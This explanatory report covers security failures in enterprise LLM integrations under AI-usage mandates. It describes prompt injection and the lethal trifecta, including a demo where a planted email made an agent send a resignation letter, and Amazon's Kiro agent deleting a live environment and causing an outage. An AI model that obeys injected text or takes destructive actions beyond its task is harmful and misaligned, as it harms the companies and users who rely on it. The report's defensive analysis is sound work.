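# Security failures from mandate-driven enterprise LLM integration

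## Background: adoption mandates, connected language models and deployment review

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. Since 2023, many companies have connected LLMs to their email, files, customer records and production systems, often while management set targets for how much employees should use AI. Some of these connections have exposed confidential data, given attackers access or caused outages.

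An LLM integration is any connection that lets a model read a company's data or act in its systems. For example, a purchasing manager might have an assistant that reads her mail and files and can send messages for her. She asks it to find out what a steel supplier wants to change in a contract and to reply to him. Most of the failures that occur in larger integrations can also occur in this one.

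### From a request to an action

The model itself contains none of her mail, so when she submits the request, ordinary software searches her mailbox and folders, picks the passages that look relevant and pastes them into the model's input beside her request. This step is called retrieval, or "grounding" in Microsoft's term for it in 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant of this kind. Copilot gathers material from the emails, chats and documents the user can open, adds it to the prompt, sends the prompt to the model and returns the answer to the app. The model therefore processes one long text in which the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and the supplier's email follow one another.

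The assistant needs tools to act. The developer gives the model a list of them ("send email", "create calendar entry") and a format for requesting one. When the model outputs such a request, known as a tool call, the surrounding program carries it out. Sanfilippo, in *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture*, gives the typical case of a user who asks for a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking product, covering the changes in the last email from Jim and due by the next maintenance date. The assistant has to find the email, work out the date and create the ticket in a second product. An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses tools in this way and acts on the results. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the agency's counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that people build such systems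 to run without continuous human intervention. An agent that misreads the contract may send a bad paragraph to the supplier, whereas a chatbot would only write it.

The assistant also needs permission to open the mailbox. It can use the user's own permissions, as Copilot does, which according to Microsoft reaches only what the signed-in user may already see. This keeps the assistant out of other people's mail, but it also lets the assistant read any file the company has shared with that user by mistake. If someone in human resources left a salary spreadsheet open to all staff three years ago, the purchasing manager has been allowed to read it ever since but has never come across it. The assistant may find it in a second when it searches on her behalf. Microsoft therefore tells customers to use the permission settings of their file stores so that the right groups have access to the right content.

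The company can instead give the assistant its own account, with fixed rights, and let many employees use the assistant. A junior employee may then be able to use it to get information or take actions that their own account would not allow. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a user with low privileges gets a more privileged program to misuse its access.

Both arrangements go wrong more easily when the assistant has excessive permissions, meaning more access or power to act than the task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples: a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. One possible result is data leakage, in which data reaches a person or system that should not have it. This can happen without an attacker, as with the salary spreadsheet in the purchasing manager's answer.

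Connecting the assistant to another product, such as the customer database, usually involves an access token. The manager clicks "allow" once, the database issues a long string of characters, and the assistant's maker stores it and presents it each time the assistant connects. OAuth, the common standard for this, is designed so that the maker never learns her password. But anyone who holds the token can generally use it until it expires or somebody revokes it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers steal tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or guard them badly, and that a thief then works under a trusted identity whose activity monitoring tools treat as normal. A vendor that stores tokens for hundreds of customers is an obvious target, however good its language model is.

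### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose the supplier's email contains instructions for the assistant that a human reader cannot see. This is prompt injection, which is text intended to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as an email, so the attacker needs no direct access to the assistant. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that a recruiter's screening system approves it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, because a model may process a planted instruction and still carry on with the user's task.

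Older software had a similar weakness and largely overcame it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for years attackers typed SQL commands into web forms and had the database run them. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database in a separate slot so that it can never be interpreted as a command. David C argues that language models have no such slot. A model only predicts the next token (a word fragment, unrelated to access tokens) from the tokens that came before.

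Developers mark outside content by putting it between special delimiters, labeling it as tool output, or adding a warning not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that this is partly because models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label.

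There is also a mathematical argument that no amount of training can close the gap completely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider the list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, and ask how well anyone could tell from those numbers whether the text came from the trusted or the untrusted part of the input. If both are equally likely, the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

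$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. With a TV of 0.9 the guesser still errs one time in twenty. Words like "you" and "should" occur in instructions and in ordinary data, and at the model's entrance they get the same numbers in both, so TV is below 1 there. Pant and colleagues then add that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on tool calls, and that finite training cannot cover the unlimited ways of encoding a message. They conclude that nothing inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention.

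The proof is weakest for the model's deeper layers, where context has changed the numbers. It assumes the overlap there, which is reasonable given how often attacks have worked. The theorem is about guarantees and does not give an attack rate. It also does not apply to a separate program outside the model that decides whether a tool call may go ahead, which is why practical advice tends to favour such programs.

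Measured success rates for prompt injection attacks have fallen considerably. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* quotes OpenAI's concession in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic has since tested its model Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and no attack succeeded. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, against 5.5 percent for the previous model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic release, records a further improvement. A 2 percent rate might be tolerable for a tool that reads only internal documents, but anyone in the world can email the purchasing manager and can keep trying for free.

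### The lethal trifecta

An injection can lead to data theft only if the assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the lethal trifecta in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The purchasing manager's assistant meets all three conditions because it can read her private contract folder, reads emails from strangers and can send mail. A stranger's email could make it look up what she pays other suppliers and forward the figures.

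If the assistant has no access to private data and can read only the message it is answering, a planted instruction may still produce a foolish reply in her name, but the assistant can't attach the price list.

If the assistant has access to the folder again but reads only what colleagues have written, a stranger can no longer reach it through untrusted content. This is hard to arrange because colleagues' folders are full of other people's text, such as supplier brochures, CVs and forwarded threads.

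One defense is to let the assistant read both private data and untrusted content, but only allow it to display text on the user's screen. An injection can still distort a summary, but it can't send confidential prices outside the company. Blocking every outbound route is difficult because the routes are hard to find. Willison points out that a request to another website, an image that loads from one, or a link that the user clicks can each carry data away, so switching off "send email" is not enough.

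A mail assistant that cannot read incoming mail or open files is of little use, so vendors mostly focus on stopping data from leaving. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers found this vulnerability between 2023 and 2025, and says that vendors usually fixed it by blocking the way data could get out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such a safeguard in ChatGPT. Software detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and either shows it to the user for confirmation or blocks it.

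The trifecta is a test for data theft, but some injections do harm without stealing data. In a demonstration that eWeek describes, OpenAI planted a malicious email in a test inbox. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI uses broader terms that cover such cases, saying that an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the inbox was the source and the ability to send email was the sink.

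David C passes on a simple rule that would deal with both kinds of attack: when a model processes a text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While the assistant reads the supplier's email, it should be able to do only what the supplier could do. Applied strictly, though, the rule would stop the assistant from opening the contract while reading the email, and its task was to compare the two. The security of these products depends largely on how much usefulness a company will give up, and a target for AI use affects that choice.

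### What counts as a failure, and what a mandate can explain

Security engineers protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, integrity means that nobody changes data or settings without authority, and availability means that the system works when people need it. Stolen prices breach confidentiality, and a forged resignation breaches integrity. Availability can suffer too. The Australian Signals Directorate describes agents that keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until their tool calls strain the system's resources. No attacker starts this, but an outage can still count as a security failure if an integration had the power to cause it and nothing limited that power.

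For each failure, it matters whether harm was realized or a flaw was only demonstrated. Realized harm means a real party suffered a consequence, such as customers losing data, a shop going offline or staff seeing records they should not have seen. A demonstrated flaw is one that researchers showed an attacker could exploit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and classes EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. A demonstrated flaw can be technically more serious than one that caused harm, but it is weaker evidence of how much connected models have harmed companies so far.

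An account of a failure should also identify which check would have caught it. A deployment review is the set of checks that an integration must pass before it goes live or gains new access. For the purchasing manager's assistant, a reviewer would ask who can put text in front of the model, which folders it can open, how data can leave, where its access tokens are stored and how to switch it off. A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate illustrates why new access needs a new review. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and examines the permissions only at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments. It is easy to name the missing check in hindsight, so a check should count only if a reviewer could have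 run it beforehand with what people knew at the time. Even if a review finds the problem, a manager may accept the risk and launch.

An adoption mandate is a management requirement, target or ranking that pushes employees or teams to use AI. Ranking departments by weekly use is a mandate, but buying licences and offering them to staff is not. A mandate could plausibly lead a company to shorten a review or grant overly broad permissions. Companies with and without mandates can also take such shortcuts for convenience, as the company in the procurement scenario did.

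The mandate link is a grade for how well the sources connect a particular failure to a mandate. It is documented if a source with knowledge of the event, such as an internal report or an employee who took part, connects the two. It is plausible if no such source does, but a mandate covered the people or the tool at the time and haste could cause that kind of failure. It is absent if the sources show no mandate relevant to the failure, though one may have existed without being reported outside the company.

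A security failure at a company with a mandate was not necessarily caused by the mandate. Suppose that 80 of every 100 large companies had a mandate and that mandates made no difference to security. Other things being equal, about 80 of every 100 failures would then happen at companies with a mandate, and a list of those failures would seem to implicate mandates. Better evidence would be a comparison with similar companies that set no targets, or a record of a decision to skip a check or widen a permission in order to meet a target.

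## How usage targets change what employees do with AI

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) at the University of Hong Kong compared branches of one company that faced different AI targets in the same month. They had the full text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees typed into an internal assistant. They were studying wasted effort rather than security, but their logs cover everyone, whereas press reports about AI targets rest on a few employees' accounts.

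### A quota of 200 queries a month

The company, which the researchers give the pseudonym MedTech Corp, makes medical devices in China. On March 1, 2025, it opened the assistant to all employees outside production. The assistant was a chat interface to DeepSeek language models that the company had trained further on its technical documents, customer records and regulatory archives. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to get a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. But only 14.8 percent of employees had submitted a query by the end of March.

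On March 31 the chief executive's office ordered all employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. According to Gong, Li and Pu's earlier case note, *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (2026), an employee who fell below 180 for the first time got a formal warning, and one who kept missing the target was fined 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay. The share of employees who had tried the assistant rose to 46 percent by the end of April and 59.1 percent by the end of June, so about four in ten had still never used it despite the fines.

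The researchers inferred from the logs that employees were gaming the usage target. Among employees who used the assistant at all in a given month, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 percent submitted no more than 220. People who used it as their work required would submit exactly 200 only by chance. Daily use also rose late in the month, from about 3 percent of the month's queries on each workday in the first half to 7 to 8 percent on each of the last few workdays.

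The text of the queries gave the most direct evidence. Under the 200-query target, 31 percent of all queries were low quality, which the researchers defined as exactly repeating a query the same employee had submitted earlier that month, or being personal or off-task. Off-task queries included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. A language model classified the queries, using their text and some facts about the employee's job. On a test sample of 1,000 queries, its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

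That figure could be wrong in either direction. Some employees may repeat a question because the first answer was bad, although repeats clustered near the deadline. An employee who rewords an old question, or asks about a product she already knows well, is counted as a genuine user. The second error is probably larger, since so few people went past 220.

### What disappeared when the target fell

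Branches reported that employees found the target of 200 queries a month time-consuming and hard to reach. In July 2025 headquarters halved it to 100 without looking at the logs. The chief executive's office announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches interpreted it differently. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched at once and eight more by December. The other 15 kept enforcing the old target to the end of the year.

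This muddle allowed Gong and colleagues to estimate the effect of the lower target. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in branches that switched with the change over the same period in branches that did not. If queries per employee fell by 35 in one branch after it switched, and by 5 in another that kept the old target, the method attributes a fall of 30 to the switch. The equation is

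$$Y_{ijt} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta\,\mathrm{LowerTarget}_{jt} + \varepsilon_{ijt},$$

where $Y_{ijt}$ is the outcome for employee $i$ in branch $j$ in month $t$, and LowerTarget is 1 once the branch has switched and 0 before. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever is constant about an employee, $\lambda_t$ absorbs whatever affected the whole company in that month, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is the remaining noise. The effect of the lower target is $\beta$.

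Nobody assigned branches to the two targets at random, so the method depends on the assumption that they would otherwise have followed similar trends. The evidence for this assumption is fairly good. Branches that switched had not been diverging from the others beforehand, and neither their size nor their earlier AI use predicted when they would switch.

The lower target cut usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30 percent of the average. Repeated and off-task queries made up 26 of the 29. Work-related queries fell by an estimated 2.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the data are compatible with a fall of up to 14. Employees who had stayed around 200 queries under the old target dropped about 39 low-quality queries a month and about 20 work-related ones, while everybody else asked about 14 more work-related queries than before. The logs do not show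 whether the work-related queries that were dropped had also been padding or were real use.

Monthly sales rose by 7 percent among the 500 or so salespeople whose individual results the researchers could see. That is surprisingly large, given that these salespeople submitted only about 30 fewer queries a month, or one to two per working day. In a separate analysis, each extra low-quality query was associated with about 0.025 percent lower sales, so the 28 fewer they submitted would account for a gain of about 0.7 percent. The rest may come from salespeople no longer rushing to fill the quota at the end of the month, or from something else that branches changed at the same time. The salespeople worked in only eight branches, and the plausible range for the effect runs from about 1 to 15 percent, so its direction is more certain than its size.

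The study cannot isolate the mandate's initial effect because every branch got the 200-query target on the same day, leaving no comparison group. Some of the rise in first use might have happened anyway as word of the new tool spread. The researchers also do not know whether employees used the answers they received.

Gong and colleagues recorded queries, first use and sales, but no security outcomes such as leaks, permissions or incidents. The assistant they describe answered questions and had no tools for sending messages or changing records, so a pointless query mostly wasted time. Such queries could do more damage with an AI agent that can take those actions. The closest thing to a confidentiality problem was that some employees told the assistant about regrets and lost friendships, and its logs stored every word for their employer.

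### Rankings at Amazon and Meta

The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays Financial Times reporting that Amazon set a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI each week. Early in 2026, Amazon also began tracking employees' token use on internal leaderboards. An in-house tool called MeshClaw lets employees create agents that can trigger code deployments, sort email and work in apps such as Slack. Some employees gave these agents unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. "There is just so much pressure to use these tools," one of them told the newspaper.

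One of the rankings, KiroRank, scored employees on their activity in Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers. Employees had built it, and Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon shut it down on May 29, about two weeks after the Financial Times story. Amazon said it was a beta version that only some employees used, but Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) describes an internal announcement that the project had achieved its goal of encouraging adoption, as well as badges that employees could earn for using the tools. Several employees believed the company had retired it because it was easy to game and wasted computing resources.

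Meta had a similar leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", which was also built by an employee and ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token consumption (Roytburg 2026, *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*). In one 30-day window, the total exceeded 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per worker. That is far more than anyone could type or read, so automated work must account for most of it. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, the ranking ended in April, and Tom's Hardware reports that it lasted only days after the press exposed it.

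A ranking that employees build for fun counts as an adoption mandate only if management uses or backs it. Amazon's 80 percent target is clearly a mandate. Claudeonomics is a borderline case, because Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, publicly endorsed the thinking behind it. He said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. He advised continuing with "no limit".

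Uber has said it used up its 2026 token budget early, heise reports. Amazon restricted who could see team-wide usage statistics, as Tom's Hardware reports, and senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

In October Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) emphasizes outcomes over the choice of tools. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported the guidance as advice to embrace AI but also to recognize when it does not help. The accompanying memo is more equivocal. According to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026), the memo calls measures such as token usage and tool adoption "deeply flawed" but says they have correlated well with the results that matter, and that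 teams and individuals who do not adopt AI or raise their output "are falling behind". It also says it is appropriate for engineers to use the measures, with care, when thinking about their own careers.

The 80 percent target remains, but Amazon has also adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure is harder to inflate than a token count, since an agent performing empty tasks produces no useful code. It also encourages AI use closer to production systems, where a careless change can do damage.

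### The case for targets

Managers set targets because many employees do not change their habits when merely offered a tool. Roytburg quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, who disliked Amazon's ranking but thought that most people will not try something new without an incentive. At the medical-device company, the assistant could save a salesperson half an hour or more per visit, yet five in six employees ignored it until the company set a quota. When the company halved the quota, work-related use stayed roughly the same. A moderate target may therefore keep most of the benefit with much less padding, although the study does not show how moderate it should be.

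Amazon also denies that it uses token counts to judge people. It told Fortune that it measures them to understand cost and efficiency and discourages their use as a measure of developer productivity. Employees doubted this in the spring. "Managers are looking at it," one said, according to The Decoder. The October memo gives them some support, since it advises managers to find out why teams around the 10th percentile of AI adoption are not using AI effectively, and to check that heavy use by teams around the 90th percentile is producing matching gains. Tilo notes that the memo does not say whether the numbers enter formal performance reviews. A measure can shape behavior without entering reviews, as long as employees believe their manager watches it.

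Usage targets could also improve security. Employees who lack a good approved tool may paste company data into an unapproved one that the company cannot monitor. In 2023, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code and meeting notes into ChatGPT, weeks after the company had allowed its use. Samsung then barred staff from using such tools on company devices. A target tied to an approved, monitored assistant could draw employees away from unapproved tools, but this would improve security only if the approved assistant is safe.

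*Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI* (Coker, 2026) describes a survey of security leaders that BlackFog published on November 4, 2026. In the survey, 47 percent said sensitive data from their organization had been exposed through an AI tool. Among those with an incident, 77 percent said a company-approved tool was involved. BlackFog sells software that stops data from leaving a company, so it gains when buyers worry about such leaks.

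This does not mean that approved tools are more dangerous than unapproved ones, since they probably get most of the use and security staff more easily notice incidents in tools they know about. The result does suggest that approving a tool does not settle what employees may put into it. In the same survey, 98 percent of organizations had a policy on AI use, but 35 percent had written rules on what employees must not enter into prompts and no technical means of enforcing them. Coker reports no survey question about usage targets, so the reported results cannot link any of the exposures to a mandate.

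### Four routes from a target to a security failure

A usage target could lead to a security failure if employees connect AI to systems unnecessarily, someone grants broad permissions to save time, reviewers cannot keep up, or managers hesitate to stop a rollout. Amazon had outages and Meta exposed internal data while both were pushing AI use, but timing alone cannot show that any of these four problems caused the incidents.

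Needless connections have the clearest link to usage targets. An employee who wants a higher token count can keep an agent busy by having it sort email or watch a Slack channel. But each such agent reads text that other people wrote and holds access that the employee would otherwise not have given to a program. A prompt injection in a stranger's email could then exploit that access, even though nobody needed the agent. The Financial Times reported that employees ran MeshClaw agents to inflate their numbers and that MeshClaw agents can reach email and deployments. It did not specify what access the agents used for padding had, and none of the coverage describes an attack or a leak through one of them. The data from the Hong Kong study are more rigorous evidence of how targets change behavior, but they concern a simple chat tool rather than an agent.

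Teams grant agents broad permissions for convenience. If a team has until Friday to get its agent into use, and the agent keeps failing because it lacks access to one folder after another, the quickest fix is to grant access to the whole drive. A usage target adds pressure to meet the deadline, but an impatient team with no target may also grant broad access, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario. In BlackFog's survey, 56 percent of respondents, and 70 percent of those in technology and telecoms, said that autonomous agents acting for employees fall outside their organization's existing controls. Such agents can keep excessive permissions for a long time before anyone notices. The survey doesn't show who granted the permissions or why, and there is little other evidence about motive.

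Reviewers fall behind when AI speeds up the work they check. *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026), a talk by an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, describes how teams there reorganized their work so that agents could run for hours on their own. Liguori says that faster implementation moves the bottleneck toward review. If a reviewer can check 20 changes a week and receives 30, the backlog after three months is about 130. The team can wait, find more reviewers, automate some of the checks or look less closely at each change. Waiting is unattractive if the company counts changes. The throughput measures in Amazon's memo include code reviews as well as code changes, so reviewers may also feel that they should review more.

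Liguori's talk is good evidence that the bottleneck moves, but it gives no evidence that Amazon's reviewers became careless. She also links the stronger deployment gains in a 50-team pilot to deliberate changes in how teams worked, which suggests that a company can plan for the extra load. BlackFog's figures point to a wider shortage of oversight. In its survey, 39 percent of security leaders said that AI adoption was moving faster than they could govern it, and only 27 percent of that group had comprehensive controls, compared with 56 percent of all respondents. However, weak controls may make security leaders feel outpaced, so the figures do not show that fast adoption weakened the controls.

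Deadlines could make the problem worse. At the medical-device company, daily use more than doubled at the end of each month. If teams had quarterly targets for launching AI integrations and behaved the same way, reviewers would get most of the requests in the last two weeks, when refusing one would mean a missed target. Nobody has measured this in the Hong Kong study or at Amazon, but a company could easily check its own records for it.

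Reluctance to stop a rollout has the least evidence behind it. A manager who has reported 85 percent weekly use to her superiors has a reason to keep the assistant running, even after a security warning. In most known cases, though, companies backed down. Amazon and Meta both closed their rankings soon after press coverage, and the medical-device company halved its quota three months after introducing it. But these changes were easy to make because they didn't interrupt anyone's work, as withdrawing an assistant that thousands of people rely on would. Fifteen of the medical-device company's branches also kept enforcing the old quota for months after headquarters had abandoned it, though unclear instructions explain this at least as well as reluctance does.

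Amazon's October memo contains a partial remedy. It tells engineers to treat a case where AI does not help as "a finding rather than a failing", in Tilo's paraphrase, and to document the reasons and take them to their manager. Engineers could report an unsafe integration the same way. However, the memo also singles out the teams with the lowest adoption for attention, and whether anyone makes such a report will depend on how managers treat those teams.

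## Amazon: the Cost Explorer outage and the retail site failures

In the winter of 2025–26, Amazon had two sets of outages that the press linked to its own AI tools. In December, a billing tool of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division, went down in part of China. In March, the retail site failed several times in one week, and for about six hours shoppers could not check out. The reports mention no attacker or leaked data, so these were failures of availability. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous employees, leaked documents and Amazon's replies, and Amazon disputes much of it.

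### An agent with an engineer's permissions

AWS Cost Explorer lets customers track their spending on cloud services. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change the system behind it. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the outage lasted 13 hours.

An environment is the collection of servers, settings and connections that a service runs on. Developers routinely delete and rebuild test environments, because nobody depends on them and a fresh copy is often the quickest way to clear a fault. Deleting a production environment, which is one that customers are using, takes the service down until the rebuild finishes.

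Public accounts of Kiro's task are vague. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times only that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Kiro treated the live system as a disposable copy or underestimated how long the rebuild would take.

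Amazon's AI tools count as an extension of the person operating them and get the same permissions, according to employees cited in Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. Kiro could therefore do whatever the engineer's role allowed, including deleting a live environment. On AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a job. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected". The employees added that a change like this would normally need a second person's approval, but that the engineers had not needed it here.

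### Where the two accounts differ

The Financial Times published its story in February 2026, and Amazon replied with a blog post that it presented as a correction. The table compares the employees' claims, as relayed by GeekWire and Techzine, with Amazon's post and its statements to reporters.

| Point | Employees, via the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A system that customers use to explore their AWS costs | Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
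| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Kiro's part | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | A "coincidence"; the post does not mention the deletion |
| Why nothing stopped it | Kiro had the operator's permissions and nobody had to give a second approval | Somebody had misconfigured the engineer's role |
| Verdict | "Small but entirely foreseeable" | "User error, not AI error" |
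| Another outage involving AI | Yes, with the assistant Amazon Q Developer | Not within AWS |

Despite the tone of Amazon's post, both sides accept that an AI tool was in use, that the outage was small and that permissions were part of the problem. Even "13 hours" and "brief" may describe the same event. Amazon says that no customer contacted it about the outage, which is believable because many companies look at Cost Explorer only when the bill is due. Customers in one of AWS's two regions (clusters of data centers) in mainland China lost the service, but the harm was slight, and computing, storage and databases kept running.

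The dispute over a second outage is mostly about where it happened. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the other incident had not affected a "customer-facing AWS service". In the blog post, it then said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". After GeekWire reported this, an AWS spokesperson said the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. So a second event did occur, and three employees said it involved Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant that Amazon relied on before Kiro. Little else about it is public.

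Agent error and user error are harder to separate. According to AWS, Kiro requests authorization by default before taking any action. Either somebody had changed that setting, or the engineer approved the deletion when Kiro asked. Amazon has not said which. If the setting had been changed, the agent's autonomy did contribute to the outage, regardless of what the role allowed. If the engineer approved the deletion, Amazon's description fits better, although people who handle such requests all day tend to stop reading them. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests a changed setting, but it is one anonymous remark about two outages.

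### Could any tool have done the same?

Amazon argues that the misconfigured role could have led to the same result with any developer tool, or with a command typed by hand. Its history supports this. In October 2025, an AWS outage far more damaging than the Kiro one lasted 15 hours and disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

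But the argument only establishes that another tool could have deleted the environment, and says nothing about how likely that was. On any given task, the chance of such an outage is the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{outage}) = P(\text{allowed}) \times P(\text{attempted} \mid \text{allowed}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{attempted}).$$

The risk of the deletion depends on how likely it is that the role permits it, that whoever or whatever holds the role then tries it, and that nothing intervenes. Amazon's argument is about permission, and Amazon is right that a faulty role permits the same actions to an engineer, a script and an agent.

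An agent is more likely than an engineer or an ordinary script to use permissions it should not have. An engineer mostly leaves extra permissions unused, because she does not know about them and does not want to take down a live service. An ordinary script deletes only what its author told it to delete. An agent works out its steps as it goes and can take any step the role permits. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, says in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) that human operators act with an understanding of the environment and of what they should not do, whereas an AI "will use whatever resources it has access to". As with the forgotten salary spreadsheet, a permissions mistake that did no harm while people worked by hand begins to matter once software explores everything it can reach.

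There is little evidence on whether agents attempt wrong deletions more often than engineers do. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told Tech Brew that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate". Amazon said there was no evidence that errors were more frequent with AI tools, but it has not published error rates for work done with or without them. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a comparison by CodeRabbit, which examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many issues in those written by AI. CodeRabbit sells code review, and its figures, from December 2025, cover written code rather than operations on live systems. Current agents may well make fewer errors than a tired engineer at some tasks, but an agent with a lower error rate can still cause more outages if it carries out many more tasks.

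The chance that a change goes through unchecked depends on the company. According to the employees, Amazon normally had a second person review such changes but did not require it in these two cases. That review is more necessary with an agent, because the agent can plan and carry out a deletion before its operator has thought about the plan.

AWS now offers ways to treat agents differently from other tools. In RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), an October interview, an AWS product manager describes context keys, which are markers in the company's permission system that distinguish an agent's actions from a human's. With these, a company could let an engineer delete a production environment but refuse the same request from an agent working under her role. Greenamyre also recommends giving autonomous agents isolated development accounts, where a deletion harms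 nobody. Such limits matter because a single tool in the toolkit covers more than 15,000 AWS APIs (the commands through which software operates AWS services). The toolkit is for developers who build on AWS, so it does not show what Amazon changed in its own operations. But offering separate controls for agents fits poorly with the claim that Kiro's involvement in December was a coincidence.

### The retail site in March 2026

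Three weeks after that dispute, Amazon was in another, this time over failures of its retail site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays Financial Times reporting that the site had suffered four high-severity incidents in a single week. NDTV summarizes internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, that describe two of them.

On Monday, March 2, the site showed wrong delivery times at checkout. According to the documents, this incident involved about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the triggers. On Thursday, March 5, shoppers lost access to checkout, account information and prices for about six hours. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in that outage, and The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems* reports that orders in North America fell by 99 percent. The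 documents trace the outage to a production change made without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon publicly blamed an erroneous code deployment, according to Tom's Hardware.

On these figures, the incident with a reported AI connection accounts for under 2 percent of the orders lost on the two days. Some coverage conflates the two incidents. Roytburg's headline attributes the retail site's crash to an AI agent's advice, but the documents connect AI only to the wrong delivery times.

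The broader accusation came from a briefing note for a meeting of retail technology staff on March 10. It described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", the engineers' term for how much a single fault takes down. The original version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the factors and, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, said Amazon had not yet fully worked out how to use such tools safely. Somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, according to Roytburg, and CNBC also reported the deletion.

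Amazon responded in a second corrective blog post that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This is almost certainly the March 2 incident, because the internal documents mention Q in connection with it. Amazon added that the cause of this incident was also "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed an engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have.

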